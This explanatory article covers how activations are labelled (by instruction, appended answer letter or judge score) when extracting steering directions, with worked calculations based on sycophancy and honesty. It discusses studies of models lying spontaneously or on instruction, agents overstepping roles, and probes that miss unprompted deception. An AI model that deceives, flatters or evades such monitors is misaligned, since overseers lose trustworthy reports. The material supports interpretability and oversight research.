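# Labelling activations by instruction or by behaviour when extracting steering directions

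## What is a steering direction, and where do its labels come from?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or rewording its prompt. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes long lists of numbers to choose each one. A researcher can add another list of numbers, called a steering direction, to these lists to make the model more likely to agree with people, refuse a request or answer in German, for example. Subtracting the steering direction should have the opposite effect.

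The usual way to find a steering direction is to run the model on texts that show a behaviour and texts that do not, record its activations, and subtract one group's average from the other's. This requires labels to sort the texts into the two groups. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, describes several sources for these labels. Some researchers label texts by an instruction placed before a question, others by an answer letter placed after it, and others by how the model responded. These labels often agree. When they disagree, the subtraction still produces a vector, but it may represent something other than the behaviour.

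### Activations and where to read them

A language model is a stack of layers; Gemma 2-2B-it, a small model from Google, has 26. After each layer the model holds one vector for every token of the text so far. That vector is the activation, and in Gemma 2-2B-it it consists of 2,304 numbers. Inside a layer, a mechanism known as attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. Neither replaces the vector. As Akar (2026) explains in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving some normalisation aside,

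$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output},$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It is what makes steering possible: a vector that someone adds at layer 13 stays in the sum for every layer above, and those layers compute on it along with everything else. The further assumption behind steering is that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers, so that moving an activation along the direction strengthens the concept. The field's name for it is the linear representation hypothesis, and it is a hypothesis.

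Chat models take text as a series of turns. A system prompt, which contains instructions on how the model should respond, often comes before the user's first message. A researcher can read activations from the prompt alone, before the model responds, or from the tokens of an answer.

The answer can also be one the model did not write. In teacher forcing, the researcher feeds the model a finished text as if the model had written it, and records the activations. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses 100 questions in which the user states a false belief, each with two ready-made answers, one endorsing the belief and one correcting it. The model processes both answers, and the activation for each is the mean over its tokens. Who wrote the text may matter as well as what it says, and *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) builds a direction from that contrast. It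 teacher-forces the model's own completion and a reference completion to the same prompt, then averages the difference in activations.

### From two groups to a direction

Write $P$ for the positive group of texts, $N$ for the negative group, and $h(x)$ for the activation that text $x$ produces at the chosen layer and token (or averaged over several tokens). The difference of means is

$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x).$$

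There are other ways of computing a direction, but this one is the most widely used, according to *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025). To steer, the researcher replaces the activation during generation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ should bring out more of the behaviour when it is positive and less when it is negative, but a value too large in either direction degrades the text. Papers differ on where to add the vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) adds it at one layer and at every token after the user's prompt, while *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* adds it at three neighbouring layers and only at the last token.

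If both groups contain the same questions, then properties of the questions, such as their topic, length and spelling, contribute equally to both averages and cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The resulting direction contains whatever differs between the groups on average. That includes the behaviour, if the labels tracked it, as well as differences the researcher never had in mind.

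### Three ways to label sycophancy

In this literature, sycophancy means agreeing with the user regardless of merit. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests for it with prompts in which someone wants agreement with a debatable opinion, praise for mediocre work, confirmation of a false belief or approval of a dubious plan. Panickssery and colleagues give an example of the last kind, in which the user thinks that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asks for the model's view. With the sycophancy direction added at a coefficient of 2, Llama 2 responds enthusiastically to the idea, and at −2 it politely declines to recommend the diet.

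To build that direction from instruction labels, a researcher puts the dessert question to the model twice, first with a system prompt telling it to agree with whatever the user says, then with a system prompt telling it to be candid. Activations from the first run go into the positive group and those from the second into the negative group. The labels don't depend on what the model answers, and the model may not have answered at all. Wehner and colleagues give a similar example from Zou and colleagues (2023), in which some inputs instruct the model to be honest, others instruct it to lie, and the direction is the difference between the two sets of activations.

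An answer-token label comes from the answer appended to the question, without any such instruction. The question now ends with two options, (A) for "yes, a fine idea" and (B) for "no, it isn't", and the researcher appends "A" to one copy and "B" to the other. The researcher then labels the activation at each letter, positive if that option agrees with the user and negative if it doesn't. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, uses questions of this form.

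A judge label is based on an answer the model has written. A second model, the judge, scores the answer for sycophancy. Activations from high-scoring answers go into the positive group and those from low-scoring answers into the negative group. Researchers often combine the score with an instruction. They elicit answers with opposite system prompts, then discard those whose score does not match the prompt, a step known as judge filtering. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) adopt this procedure from Chen and colleagues (2025), whose "persona vectors" are directions for character traits. Geng, Abend and colleagues keep only answers that score above 70 or below 30 on a scale from 0 to 100.

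*Mind Your Own Role* (2026) labels activations both by instruction and by behaviour. It studies teams of language-model agents in which each agent has an assigned role and sometimes oversteps it. One comparison takes the same subtask with and without the role instruction, so that only the prompt differs. The other takes agents with the same role instruction and compares runs in which they kept to the role with runs in which they overstepped it. Both comparisons are about "the role", but there is no reason why they should yield the same vector.

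### The four cases

When a model answers questions with and without a system prompt instruction to be sycophantic, each answer falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the model was instructed to be sycophantic and whether its answer was sycophantic. In practice, "not instructed" can mean that the prompt leaves out the instruction or that it gives the opposite one.

The answer-token rule fits this scheme only by analogy, since it has no instruction and no written answer. In its column below, the appended letter replaces the instruction, and the letter the model would have picked by itself replaces the behaviour.

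| Case | In the dessert example | Instruction label | Answer-token label | Judge label alone | Judge filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed and complied | Told to agree, praises the diet | Positive | Positive | Positive | Keeps as positive |
| Instructed but did not comply | Told to agree, warns against the diet | Positive: mislabels the behaviour | Positive, against the model's own choice | Negative | Discards |
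| Not instructed yet showed the behaviour | Not told to agree, praises the diet anyway | Negative: mislabels the behaviour | Negative, against the model's own choice | Positive | Discards |
| Neither | Not told to agree, warns against the diet | Negative | Negative | Negative | Keeps as negative |

Whether a label is wrong depends on what the direction is for. If a researcher wants a direction for *having been told to flatter*, instruction labels are correct and the judge's verdict would be the wrong label. Instruction labels become a problem when someone uses them to build a direction and then calls it the sycophancy direction.

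The answer-token rule always labels the text correctly, because the researcher puts the sycophantic letter in the positive copy. But if the model would have produced the other letter, its activation reflects reading a sycophantic answer, which may or may not resemble the activation of a model about to give one.

Judge labels match the behaviour only as far as the judge can recognise it. The judge is also a language model and makes errors, which is why *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares the judge's assessments of sycophancy and other traits with those of human raters. Filtering also leaves fewer answers to average. The two remaining groups still differ in their instructions as well as their behaviour, since every answer in the positive group flattered the user and was also produced under an instruction to do so.

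The choice between instruction labels and judge labels matters more when more answers fall in the two middle rows. The number in the second row depends on the compliance rate, which is the share of instructed responses that show the behaviour. The number in the third depends on how often the model shows the behaviour without being instructed to. If the model always complied and never flattered unprompted, both kinds of label would sort every answer identically. With sycophancy, both rows are likely to contain some answers. A model may refuse to endorse a plain falsehood even when instructed to, and one whose training rewarded pleasing people may well endorse a bad plan without being told to.

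### What a direction captures, and how well it steers

The first of two separate questions about a finished direction $d$ is what it captures. We can test this by computing the inner product $\langle h, d\rangle$ for activations $h$ that weren't used to build the direction, and seeing which ones score high. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) summarises such scores with the AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. The AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. If the test examples are labelled by the same rule that produced the direction, a high AUC shows only that the direction reproduces that rule. To learn whether the direction captures the instruction or the behaviour, we have to look at answers where the two labels differ, which are in the middle rows of the table.

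The other question is how well the direction steers. To test this, researchers add $\alpha d$ during generation and measure how the behaviour changes with $\alpha$. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) fit a straight line to the model's average leaning towards the target answer across a range of $\alpha$ values, and use the slope as their measure of "steerability". A negative slope means that the direction has the opposite of its intended effect.

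A direction that is good at one of these jobs may not be good at the other. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, say that much interpretability work implicitly assumes it will be. A toy case shows that this assumption is unsafe. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, $(a, b)$. Later layers use $a$ to set how far the answer agrees with the user. The number $b$ records whether the system prompt asked for agreement, and later layers don't use it. The four cases, in the order of the table, are $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$.

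The direction $(0,1)$ separates instructed from uninstructed answers without error, but adding it doesn't change the output. Adding $(1,4)$ raises $a$, so it does steer towards sycophancy. But its scores for the four cases are 5, 4, 1 and 0, and a candid answer given under instructions to flatter scores 4 while unprompted flattery scores 1. Its scores therefore depend more on the instruction than on the behaviour. With equal numbers in each case, its AUC for the behaviour would still be 0.75, because it misranks only the pairs that compare those two cases. The direction $(1,0)$ also steers towards sycophancy, and it separates sycophantic from candid answers without error.

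Many researchers scale their directions to a common length, and at equal length $(1,4)$ moves $a$ only about a quarter as far as $(1,0)$ does. It would need a larger coefficient to move $a$ as far. In a real model, where the extra component may have some effect of its own, larger coefficients spoil the text.

The part of the toy case where steering succeeds generalises. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that if later layers are insensitive to some vector $v_0$, then $d$ and $d + v_0$ have the same effect on the output, at least to a first approximation, and that there are infinitely many such vectors. So a direction can steer well even if much of it represents something unrelated to the behaviour, and we can't detect this by observing how the steered model behaves.

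The converse failure, good detection with poor steering, can have more than one cause. The simplest is that later layers make little use of the detected information when producing the behaviour. Galeone and colleagues study a case of this kind, in which the activations distinguish invented places from real ones but the direction that makes the model decline to answer is a different one. Timing is another possible cause. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the state just before a model produces a behaviour from the state after the behaviour has appeared in the text. An activation read in the middle of a flattering answer may mostly record that flattery has occurred, which makes flattery easy to detect but does not necessarily help produce more of it. A third possible cause, which taking a difference of means does not rule out, is that the direction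 has the wrong sign for steering. Torop and colleagues, who work with the outputs of individual attention heads rather than the whole residual stream, use the term "inverted steering vector" for a direction that scores the positive examples higher but suppresses the behaviour when added.

Whether a direction is good therefore depends on its use. A direction that tracks the instruction to flatter may still be useful for increasing or reducing sycophancy, since a model in the state that instruction produces will often flatter. Monitoring a deployed model for flattery that nobody requested requires a direction that scores high in the third row of the table, and successful steering is no evidence that a direction does so.

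## What does each labelling rule put into the direction?

A model's responses to sycophantic and candid system prompts differ in both instruction and behaviour, and the labelling rule determines how much of each difference ends up in the direction. A simple model of the activation is enough to calculate the amounts. This calculation is an illustration, not a published result, and the lengths and rates in its worked example are invented.

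### An additive model

Let $I$ equal 1 if the prompt told the model to flatter and 0 if it did not. Let $B$ equal 1 if the response flatters and 0 if it does not. Suppose the activation is

$$h = c + I\,u + B\,w + \varepsilon.$$

The instruction adds the vector $u$ to the activation, and the behaviour adds $w$. The constant $c$ is the same for every response, and the noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero in every group. The behaviour occurs at rate $p_1$ (the compliance rate) with the instruction and at rate $p_0$ without it.

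*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a concept vector as the direction from one value of a concept to another, such as from English to Russian. Both $u$ and $w$ are directions in this sense. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits the activations for tasks with three inputs into an overall mean, a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs and a term for all three. The additive model has only the mean and the terms for each input.

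Averaging over the positive group $P$ and the negative group $N$ and subtracting removes $c$. If the groups are large, it removes nearly all of the noise too. What remains is

$$d = \Delta_I\,u + \Delta_B\,w,$$

where $\Delta_I$ is the share of instructed responses in $P$ minus their share in $N$, and $\Delta_B$ is the share of flattering responses in $P$ minus their share in $N$. In this model, a labelling rule affects the direction only through these two numbers.

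For the worked example, let $u$ and $w$ be at right angles, with lengths 2 and 3, and let $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_0 = 0.05$. Suppose the model writes 500 responses with the instruction and 500 without it. (*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) also starts from 500 per group, using 20 questions, five system prompts and five samples of each combination.) With the instruction, 300 responses flatter and 200 do not. Without it, 25 flatter and 475 do not. If the aim is a direction for the behaviour, a natural measure of success is the cosine similarity between $d$ and $w$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

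### Instruction labels

Instruction labels put all 500 instructed responses in $P$ and the other 500 in $N$, so $\Delta_I = 1$ and $\Delta_B = p_1 - p_0$:

$$d = u + (p_1 - p_0)\,w.$$

In the example, the behaviour contributes $0.55w$, which has length 1.65, and the instruction contributes a vector of length 2. The direction's cosine with $w$ is $1.65/\sqrt{2^2 + 1.65^2}$, or about 0.64.

Even a high compliance rate can put little of the behaviour into the direction if the behaviour is also common without the instruction, because the shared part cancels. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares how often models lie when lying is merely useful with how often they lie when told to. The rates are 9.38% and 87.50% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and 53.12% and 85.94% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two models lie about equally often when told to, but $p_1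 - p_0$ is 0.78 for Gemini and 0.33 for DeepSeek. With vectors of length 2 and 3, the cosines would be about 0.76 and 0.44.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often instruction labels and behaviour agree. With equal groups, they agree on a share

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - p_0) + p_1\right]$$

of the responses, which is 0.775 in the example. Since $p_1 - p_0 = 2\gamma - 1$, a researcher can calculate the weight on $w$ by counting behaviours, without recording any activations. Jayabahu measured these rates in a game where a rival asks the model for a secret bit. Gemma-2-9B never lied when told to be honest and always lied when told to lie, so the weight is 1. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% and 68.8% of the time, for a weight of 0.57. With a weaker instruction, which only asked the model to consider whether revealing the bit was wise, Gemma lied 3.8% of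 the time. Instruction labels would then give almost pure $u$.

Teacher-forcing identical text under opposite instructions removes the behaviour's contribution to the direction. $B$ has the same value on both sides, so $\Delta_B = 0$, $d = u$, and the cosine with $w$ is 0. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses training data of this kind, pairing each factual statement with an honest and a dishonest system prompt, but fits a logistic regression classifier instead of taking a difference of means. Jayabahu's results suggest that $u$ is far from zero in practice. He inserted responses that did not mention the secret bit's value, so none of them was a lie. A classifier could still identify which instruction preceded them, with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.95 on new episodes and new wordings.

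The prompt used for the negative group affects what $u$ contains. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one direction for Kantian and one for utilitarian reasoning. Each direction contrasts an instruction to apply the framework with a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. Only the first instruction requests a framework, so each direction can include the effect of requesting any framework as well as the effect of requesting that particular one. Xu and Sun therefore write the directions as $s + e$ and $s - e$, where $s$ is the part they share. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, $e$ made up only 5–8% of a direction's squared length. Subtracting one framework's activations from the other's would have cancelled $s$. Similarly, contrasting "agree with whatever the user says" with "be candid" cancels any effect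 the two instructions share, which would remain in $u$ if "agree with whatever the user says" were contrasted with an empty system prompt.

### Judge labels

Judge filtering keeps the 300 instructed responses that flattered and the 475 uninstructed ones that did not. All of $P$ had the instruction and showed the behaviour, and none of $N$ did either, so

$$d = u + w.$$

The cosine with $w$ is $3/\sqrt{13}$, or about 0.83. It rose from 0.64 only because filtering increased the weight on $w$ while the weight on $u$ stayed at 1.

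Filtering therefore removes the mislabelled cases but not the instruction. It raises the correlation between $I$ and $B$ from 0.59 to 1, because $I = B$ in every response that remains. Apart from noise, the remaining activations are $c$ in one group and $c + u + w$ in the other, so any two vectors with the same sum as $u$ and $w$ would explain them equally well. More responses, a more accurate judge or a trained classifier would not separate $u$ from $w$, because "instructed" and "flattering" are now the same labels. Jayabahu calls complete agreement between two candidate labels "perfect aliasing". He studies it in classifiers meant to detect truth, which researchers often train on examples where the true answer is also the answer the task calls for. Judge filtering deliberately creates the same situation by discarding the only 225 responses in which instruction and behaviour differ.

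A researcher could keep those responses and sort all 1,000 by the judge's verdict. $P$ then has 325 flattering responses, of which 300 (92%) had the instruction. $N$ has 675 candid responses, of which 200 (30%) had it. The direction is

$$d = \left[P(I{=}1 \mid B{=}1) - P(I{=}1 \mid B{=}0)\right]u + w \approx 0.63\,u + w,$$

and its cosine with $w$ is about 0.92. Some of the instruction remains because it makes flattery more likely, so most flattering responses come from prompts that asked for flattery. The term in $u$ vanishes only if the instruction has no effect on the behaviour.

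Applying judge labels within one instruction group removes $u$ completely. Among the 500 instructed responses, $P$ has the 300 that flattered and $N$ has the 200 that did not. All 500 had the instruction, so $\Delta_I = 0$, $d = w$ and the cosine is 1. This method needs enough responses of both kinds under the same prompt. If the model always complied, the instructed group would have no responses for $N$. The uninstructed group has only 25 flattering responses, and the average of 25 activations is noisy. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the 2,304 numbers in an activation of Gemma 2-2B-it. The cosine would then be about 0.95 in the uninstructed group and 0.99 in the instructed one.

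| Labelling rule | Positive group | Negative group | Direction | Cosine with $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction labels | 500 instructed | 500 uninstructed | $u + 0.55w$ | 0.64 |
| Identical text, opposite instructions | Same text, instructed | Same text, uninstructed | $u$ | 0 |
| Judge filtering | 300 instructed and flattering | 475 uninstructed and candid | $u + w$ | 0.83 |
| Judge labels, both groups pooled | 325 flattering | 675 candid | $0.63u + w$ | 0.92 |
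| Judge labels, instructed group only | 300 flattering | 200 candid | $w$ | 1 |

### Answer-token labels

With answer-token labels the prompt contains no instruction to flatter, but the appended letter has its own effect on the activation. Let $a$ be the difference between the activation at "A" and at "B", whatever the options say, and let $w$ now be the effect of a letter that stands for the sycophantic option. If "A" is the sycophantic answer in a share $r$ of the pairs, then a share $r$ of the positive group and a share $1 - r$ of the negative group end in "A". The difference of means is

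$$d = (2r - 1)\,a + w.$$

Let $a$ have length 4 and be at right angles to $w$, and let $r$ be 0.7. The letter term then has length $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$, and the cosine with $w$ is $3/\sqrt{9 + 2.56}$, or about 0.88. If "A" were always the sycophantic answer, the cosine would be 0.6.

Something close to that extreme can arise by accident. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) contrasts a model's successes and failures on items where the correct label is "contradiction". The model outputs "contradiction" in almost every success and "entailment" in almost every failure, so the direction should approximate the difference between the two labels, whether or not it also captures something about reasoning.

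Balancing the letters, so that $r = 0.5$, removes the letter term from the difference of means. The individual pairs still contain the letter, differing by $w + a$ half of the time and by $w - a$ the other half, and this can affect other extraction methods. For example, the first principal component of the uncentred differences is the direction with the largest average squared projection. Ignoring noise, this average is 16 along $a$ and 9 along $w$, so the method would return the letter.

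### Where the model fails

The vectors $u$ and $w$ may overlap, because a model told to flatter may already be in a state similar to one that is flattering. If the cosine between $u$ and $w$ were 0.5 instead of 0, the direction extracted from identical text would have a cosine of 0.5 with $w$, even though the groups did not differ in behaviour. Judge filtering would then give a cosine of 0.92 with $w$ instead of 0.83. If the cosine between $u$ and $w$ were −0.5, filtering would give 0.76.

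The instruction and the behaviour may also interact, so that flattery on request is represented differently inside the model from spontaneous flattery. Representing this requires adding a term, $I B\,v$, to the additive model. Filtering then gives $u + w + v$. Judge labels give $w + v$ within the instructed group and $w$ within the uninstructed one, so there is no longer a single direction for the behaviour. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents* reports that models that lied without being told to used false policies, omissions and coercion less often than models that were told to lie. This gives some reason to expect an interaction, although the instructed prompt also included a deceptive role and worked examples.

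*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Classifiers trained on activations from spontaneous deception were almost perfectly accurate on instructed deception, but classifiers trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception than classifiers trained on spontaneous deception. Either an interaction or the additive model could explain this asymmetry. Under the additive model, a classifier could score activations along $u + w$, with a threshold halfway between the instructed lies and the uninstructed honest answers. If $u$ is longer than $w$, every uninstructed lie would fall below that threshold. A classifier along $w$ does not have this problem with instructed lies.

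Filtering by judge labels also affects which questions remain in each group. Suppose half of the questions ask about opinions and half about facts, and the compliance rate is 0.9 for opinions and 0.3 for facts, so the average is still 0.6. After filtering, 75% of the positive group is about opinions, compared with 50% of the negative group if $p_0$ is 0.05 for both topics. The direction then includes $0.25t$, where $t$ is the difference between the activations for the two topics. If $t$ has length 4 and is at right angles to the other vectors, the cosine with $w$ falls from 0.83 to 0.80.

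The effect is larger for judge labels within the instructed group, which looked perfect in the table. In that group, 75% of the flattering responses but only 12.5% of the candid ones are about opinions. The direction becomes $w + 0.625t$, with a cosine of 0.77, which is worse than filtering. Comparing flattering and candid responses to the same question avoids this. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the same principle to filtering, keeping a pair of responses only if the positive one scores at least 50 and the negative one below 50. Easy questions are still overrepresented, but their topic cancels because they are equally common on both sides.

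Some behaviours are so hard to elicit that no responses pass the filter. Geng and colleagues found that, for negative traits, prompts that named only the trait suppressed the model's answers, so they added a fictional character known for the trait. They still dropped traits for which too few scenarios or responses passed their checks, leaving 385 of 414.

Behaviour can also be measured by degree. If $B$ is the judge's score divided by 100, the weight on $w$ is the difference between the two groups' average values of $B$. *Neural Transparency* (2025) keeps responses to positive prompts that score above 50 and responses to negative prompts that score below 50. If the average scores were 80 and 20, the direction would be $u + 0.6w$, with a cosine of 0.67. If stricter thresholds gave averages of 90 and 10, the cosine would be 0.77. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead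 computes separate vectors for responses that the judge rates as fully playing an assigned role and those it rates as somewhat playing it. Both vectors come from the same role prompts, so subtracting one from the other would cancel most of the instruction.

Finally, activations read from response tokens reflect wording as well as behaviour. Flattering answers may contain more praise, more exclamation marks and fewer numbers, and these differences become part of $w$. Lu and colleagues found that the main directions along which their roles differ explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations on ordinary assistant responses, and they think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the response. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) averages over all tokens in a group at once, so longer responses count for more. If flattering answers were twice as long as candid ones,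 $p_1$ would in effect rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

Reading the activation before the response begins keeps the response's wording out of the direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) filters responses by a judge's score but takes the activations from the last token of the prompt. But activations at that point may contain little information about the behaviour. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, classifiers for spontaneous deception performed poorly at that position.

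### Why a large $u$ need not hurt steering

The cosine with $w$ measures what a direction captures, not how well it steers. For small coefficients, the effect of steering is roughly proportional to the length of the step. Suppose a step of length 1 along $u$ raises the tendency to flatter by $\beta$, and a step of length 1 along $w$ raises it by $\gamma_w$. For a direction of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ from $w$ towards $u$, the effect is

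$$\beta \sin\theta + \gamma_w \cos\theta.$$

If later layers ignore $u$, then $\beta = 0$. The filtered direction would need a coefficient about 1.2 times as large as pure $w$ to have the same effect, and the direction from instruction labels one about 1.6 times as large. But if the model's representation of the instruction helps cause the flattery, $\beta$ is positive and $u$ contributes to the effect. The mixed direction beats pure $w$ at equal length whenever

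$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma_w} > \frac{1 - \cos\theta}{\sin\theta}.$$

The right-hand side is about 0.30 for the filtered direction and about 0.47 for instruction labels. So a step along $u$ only needs to be about a third as effective as a step along $w$ for the instruction left over after filtering to be an advantage.

An instruction that raises flattery from 5% to 60% clearly causes flattery, but $\beta$ may still be small. The model can attend to the instruction's words at every token, so the trace they leave in the activation a researcher reads may have little effect by itself. Xu and Sun tested something close to this. They replaced the activation at the last prompt token, at every layer, with the activation from a prompt that requested an ethical framework. The model's next-token predictions matched those it made when given that prompt, but over the full response the replacement recovered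 at most a tenth of the prompt's effect in favouring the requested framework over its rival.

Jayabahu reports a contrary result. He steered a model that had been instructed to deceive its rivals, using directions from two truth classifiers. He trained the first only on cases where the truth and the prescribed answer coincide, and the second also on cases where they differ. The second classifier was better at detecting the truth, but its direction had less effect on the model's answers. At the layer he reports, when the secret bit was 1, it moved the rate of truthful answers only between 0.365 and 0.524, while the first classifier's direction moved it between 0.161 and 0.929. He tested only one setting, and because he added the same vector on every trial, the effect could be a push towards one particular answer. Still, the result shows that a direction can steer more strongly even though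 its label is ambiguous.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, across 50 behaviours, the size of the difference between positive and negative activations had no meaningful relationship with how well the direction steered. The distinction between length and effect may also help explain this finding, because a long $u$ increases that difference whether or not it influences the behaviour.

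When $u$ does help, it may also change other behaviours. In Xu and Sun's experiments, the Kantian and utilitarian directions were dominated by the shared request to apply some framework, and they changed the scores for both frameworks in much the same way. A sycophancy direction with a large $u$ could likewise increase flattery along with whatever else the model tends to do when a system prompt tells it how to behave.

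## What does a direction capture when activations are labelled by the instruction?

Much of the work that labels activations by instruction follows a procedure that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Representation Engineering*. They call it linear artificial tomography, by analogy with a brain scan. For a concept such as happiness, the researcher shows the model a range of texts and asks how much happiness each one contains. Honesty needs a different approach because it is something the model does, which they call a "function". To find a direction for it, the researcher runs the model on the same text twice, once after an "experimental" prompt that calls for honesty and once after a "reference" prompt that does not.

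### From paired prompts to a reading vector

The text consists of a user's request $q_i$ and a response $a_i$. The researcher adds one of the two prompts to the request, teacher-forces the response, and records the activation at every response token. In the notation of Zou and colleagues,

$$A_f^{\pm} = \{\,\mathrm{Rep}(M, T_f^{\pm}(q_i, a_i^k))[-1] \;\mid\; (q_i, a_i) \in S,\; 0 < k \le |a_i|\,\}.$$

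Here $T_f^{+}$ and $T_f^{-}$ are templates containing the experimental and reference prompts for the function $f$, $S$ is the set of requests and responses, and $a_i^k$ is a response cut off after its $k$-th token. $\mathrm{Rep}$ returns the activations of the model $M$, and $[-1]$ selects the activation at the last token. A response of 20 tokens therefore gives 20 activations under each prompt, in matched pairs. Zou and colleagues use every response token because they expect the model to engage with the function at each token it generates.

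By default, the requests and responses come from a general-purpose instruction dataset. Nobody has rated this data for honesty, so Zou and colleagues describe the procedure as unsupervised. But every activation is still labelled plus or minus according to its prompt.

To turn the pairs into a direction, they subtract one activation in each pair from the other and run a principal component analysis on the differences. The first principal component, along which the differences vary most, becomes the "reading vector". Before the analysis they flip the sign of every other difference, which looks odd but is necessary. Write the difference for pair $i$ as $m + e_i$, where $m$ is the average over all pairs and $e_i$ is peculiar to that pair. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average, which would remove $m$ and leave only the peculiarities. After the flips, the average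 is already close to zero, and the covariance matrix of the differences is approximately

$$m m^{\top} + \Sigma,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the $e_i$. If $m$ is long compared with the spread of the $e_i$, the first principal component points almost exactly along $m$, which is the difference of means (or nearly so, since Zou and colleagues first scale the differences to a common length). A principal component has no sign of its own, so they use the labels again to decide which end is the honest one.

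Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. With so few, the component can capture another feature that the pairs happen to share. Zou and colleagues attribute occasional poor runs on their question-answering tests to such superficial features. Later researchers mostly dropped this step. According to *DISCO* (2025), several comparisons have found the plain difference of means most effective.

### The honesty experiment contains no lies

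For honesty, Zou and colleagues use true statements from an existing dataset. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be either "an honest" or "a dishonest" person making statements about the world, and a true statement follows as the model's reply. A statement like "Paris is the capital of France" appears once after each instruction, so the reply is true even when the model is told to pretend to be dishonest.

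In every example in the dishonest group, the model was told to be dishonest but the text is truthful. All the labels are correct about the instruction, but half are wrong about whether the text is a lie. The direction is therefore $u$ alone, the effect of the instruction in the additive model.

$u$ may still have something to do with lying. After the words "Paris is the capital of", a model playing an honest person is about to say "France", while one playing a dishonest person may be about to say "Spain". The activation may already reflect this difference, even though the text so far is the same. Once "France" appears in the text, the dishonest character has told the truth and has no lie left to prepare. The equation puts activations from both moments into the same set. The reading vector could therefore contain some preparation to lie, along with whatever else the instruction changes, such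 as the kind of character the model is playing. We can't tell from the extraction procedure how much of each it contains.

### Tests with and without an instruction

The reading vector was over 90% accurate at distinguishing held-out examples with the honest instruction from those with the dishonest one. The held-out examples seem to use the same template, with true statements in both groups, so the accuracy cannot come from detecting falsehoods. The result shows that the instruction affects the activations at response tokens, and that the effect is similar enough across statements for one direction to capture it. The result is not evidence about lying, because none of the statements was a lie.

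Zou and colleagues then tried the vector on answers that the model gave without any instruction about honesty. They scored the first 40 tokens of two answers from the chat model Vicuna-33B-Uncensored at each layer. In the first, the model answered that it would admit to a teacher that it had copied a friend's homework. For the second, the user described a scenario in which the model had killed someone and did not want to get caught, and the model answered that it would tell the police it had acted in self-defence. The second answer scored as much more dishonest.

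So the vector responds to something besides the words "honest" and "dishonest" in a prompt. But two answers are very little evidence, and these two also differ in subject, so the vector may be responding to violence or to the police. Zou and colleagues found this kind of error in a direction for immorality built with the same method. The direction responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and they concluded that it may not reliably track intent.

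Another of their examples keeps the subject fixed. A student with a D− has thrown away the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grade. The model answers that it would report the D−. When the user adds that the student must avoid a bad grade, the model answers that it would claim a B+, and the dishonesty score goes up. This comparison is more convincing than the first, although the second answer also contains phrases that describe it as a lie and discuss how suspicious a B+ would look. The vector responds to such phrases too, so Zou and colleagues concede that it detects talk about lying as well as lying.

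The model also only narrowly gave the candid answer. When choosing the letter grade, it gave "D" a probability of 39.8% and "C" 37.3%. A judge who reads only the finished text would label this answer honest, but the activations may reflect how close the model came to lying. Zou and colleagues see this as an advantage of reading activations, though it also makes it harder to say what the right score would have been.

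### Steering on TruthfulQA

Adding the honesty vector made the model tell the truth in every case Zou and colleagues tried, and subtracting it made a previously truthful model lie. For a quantitative test, they used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model is right if it assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other, and it doesn't have to write an answer.

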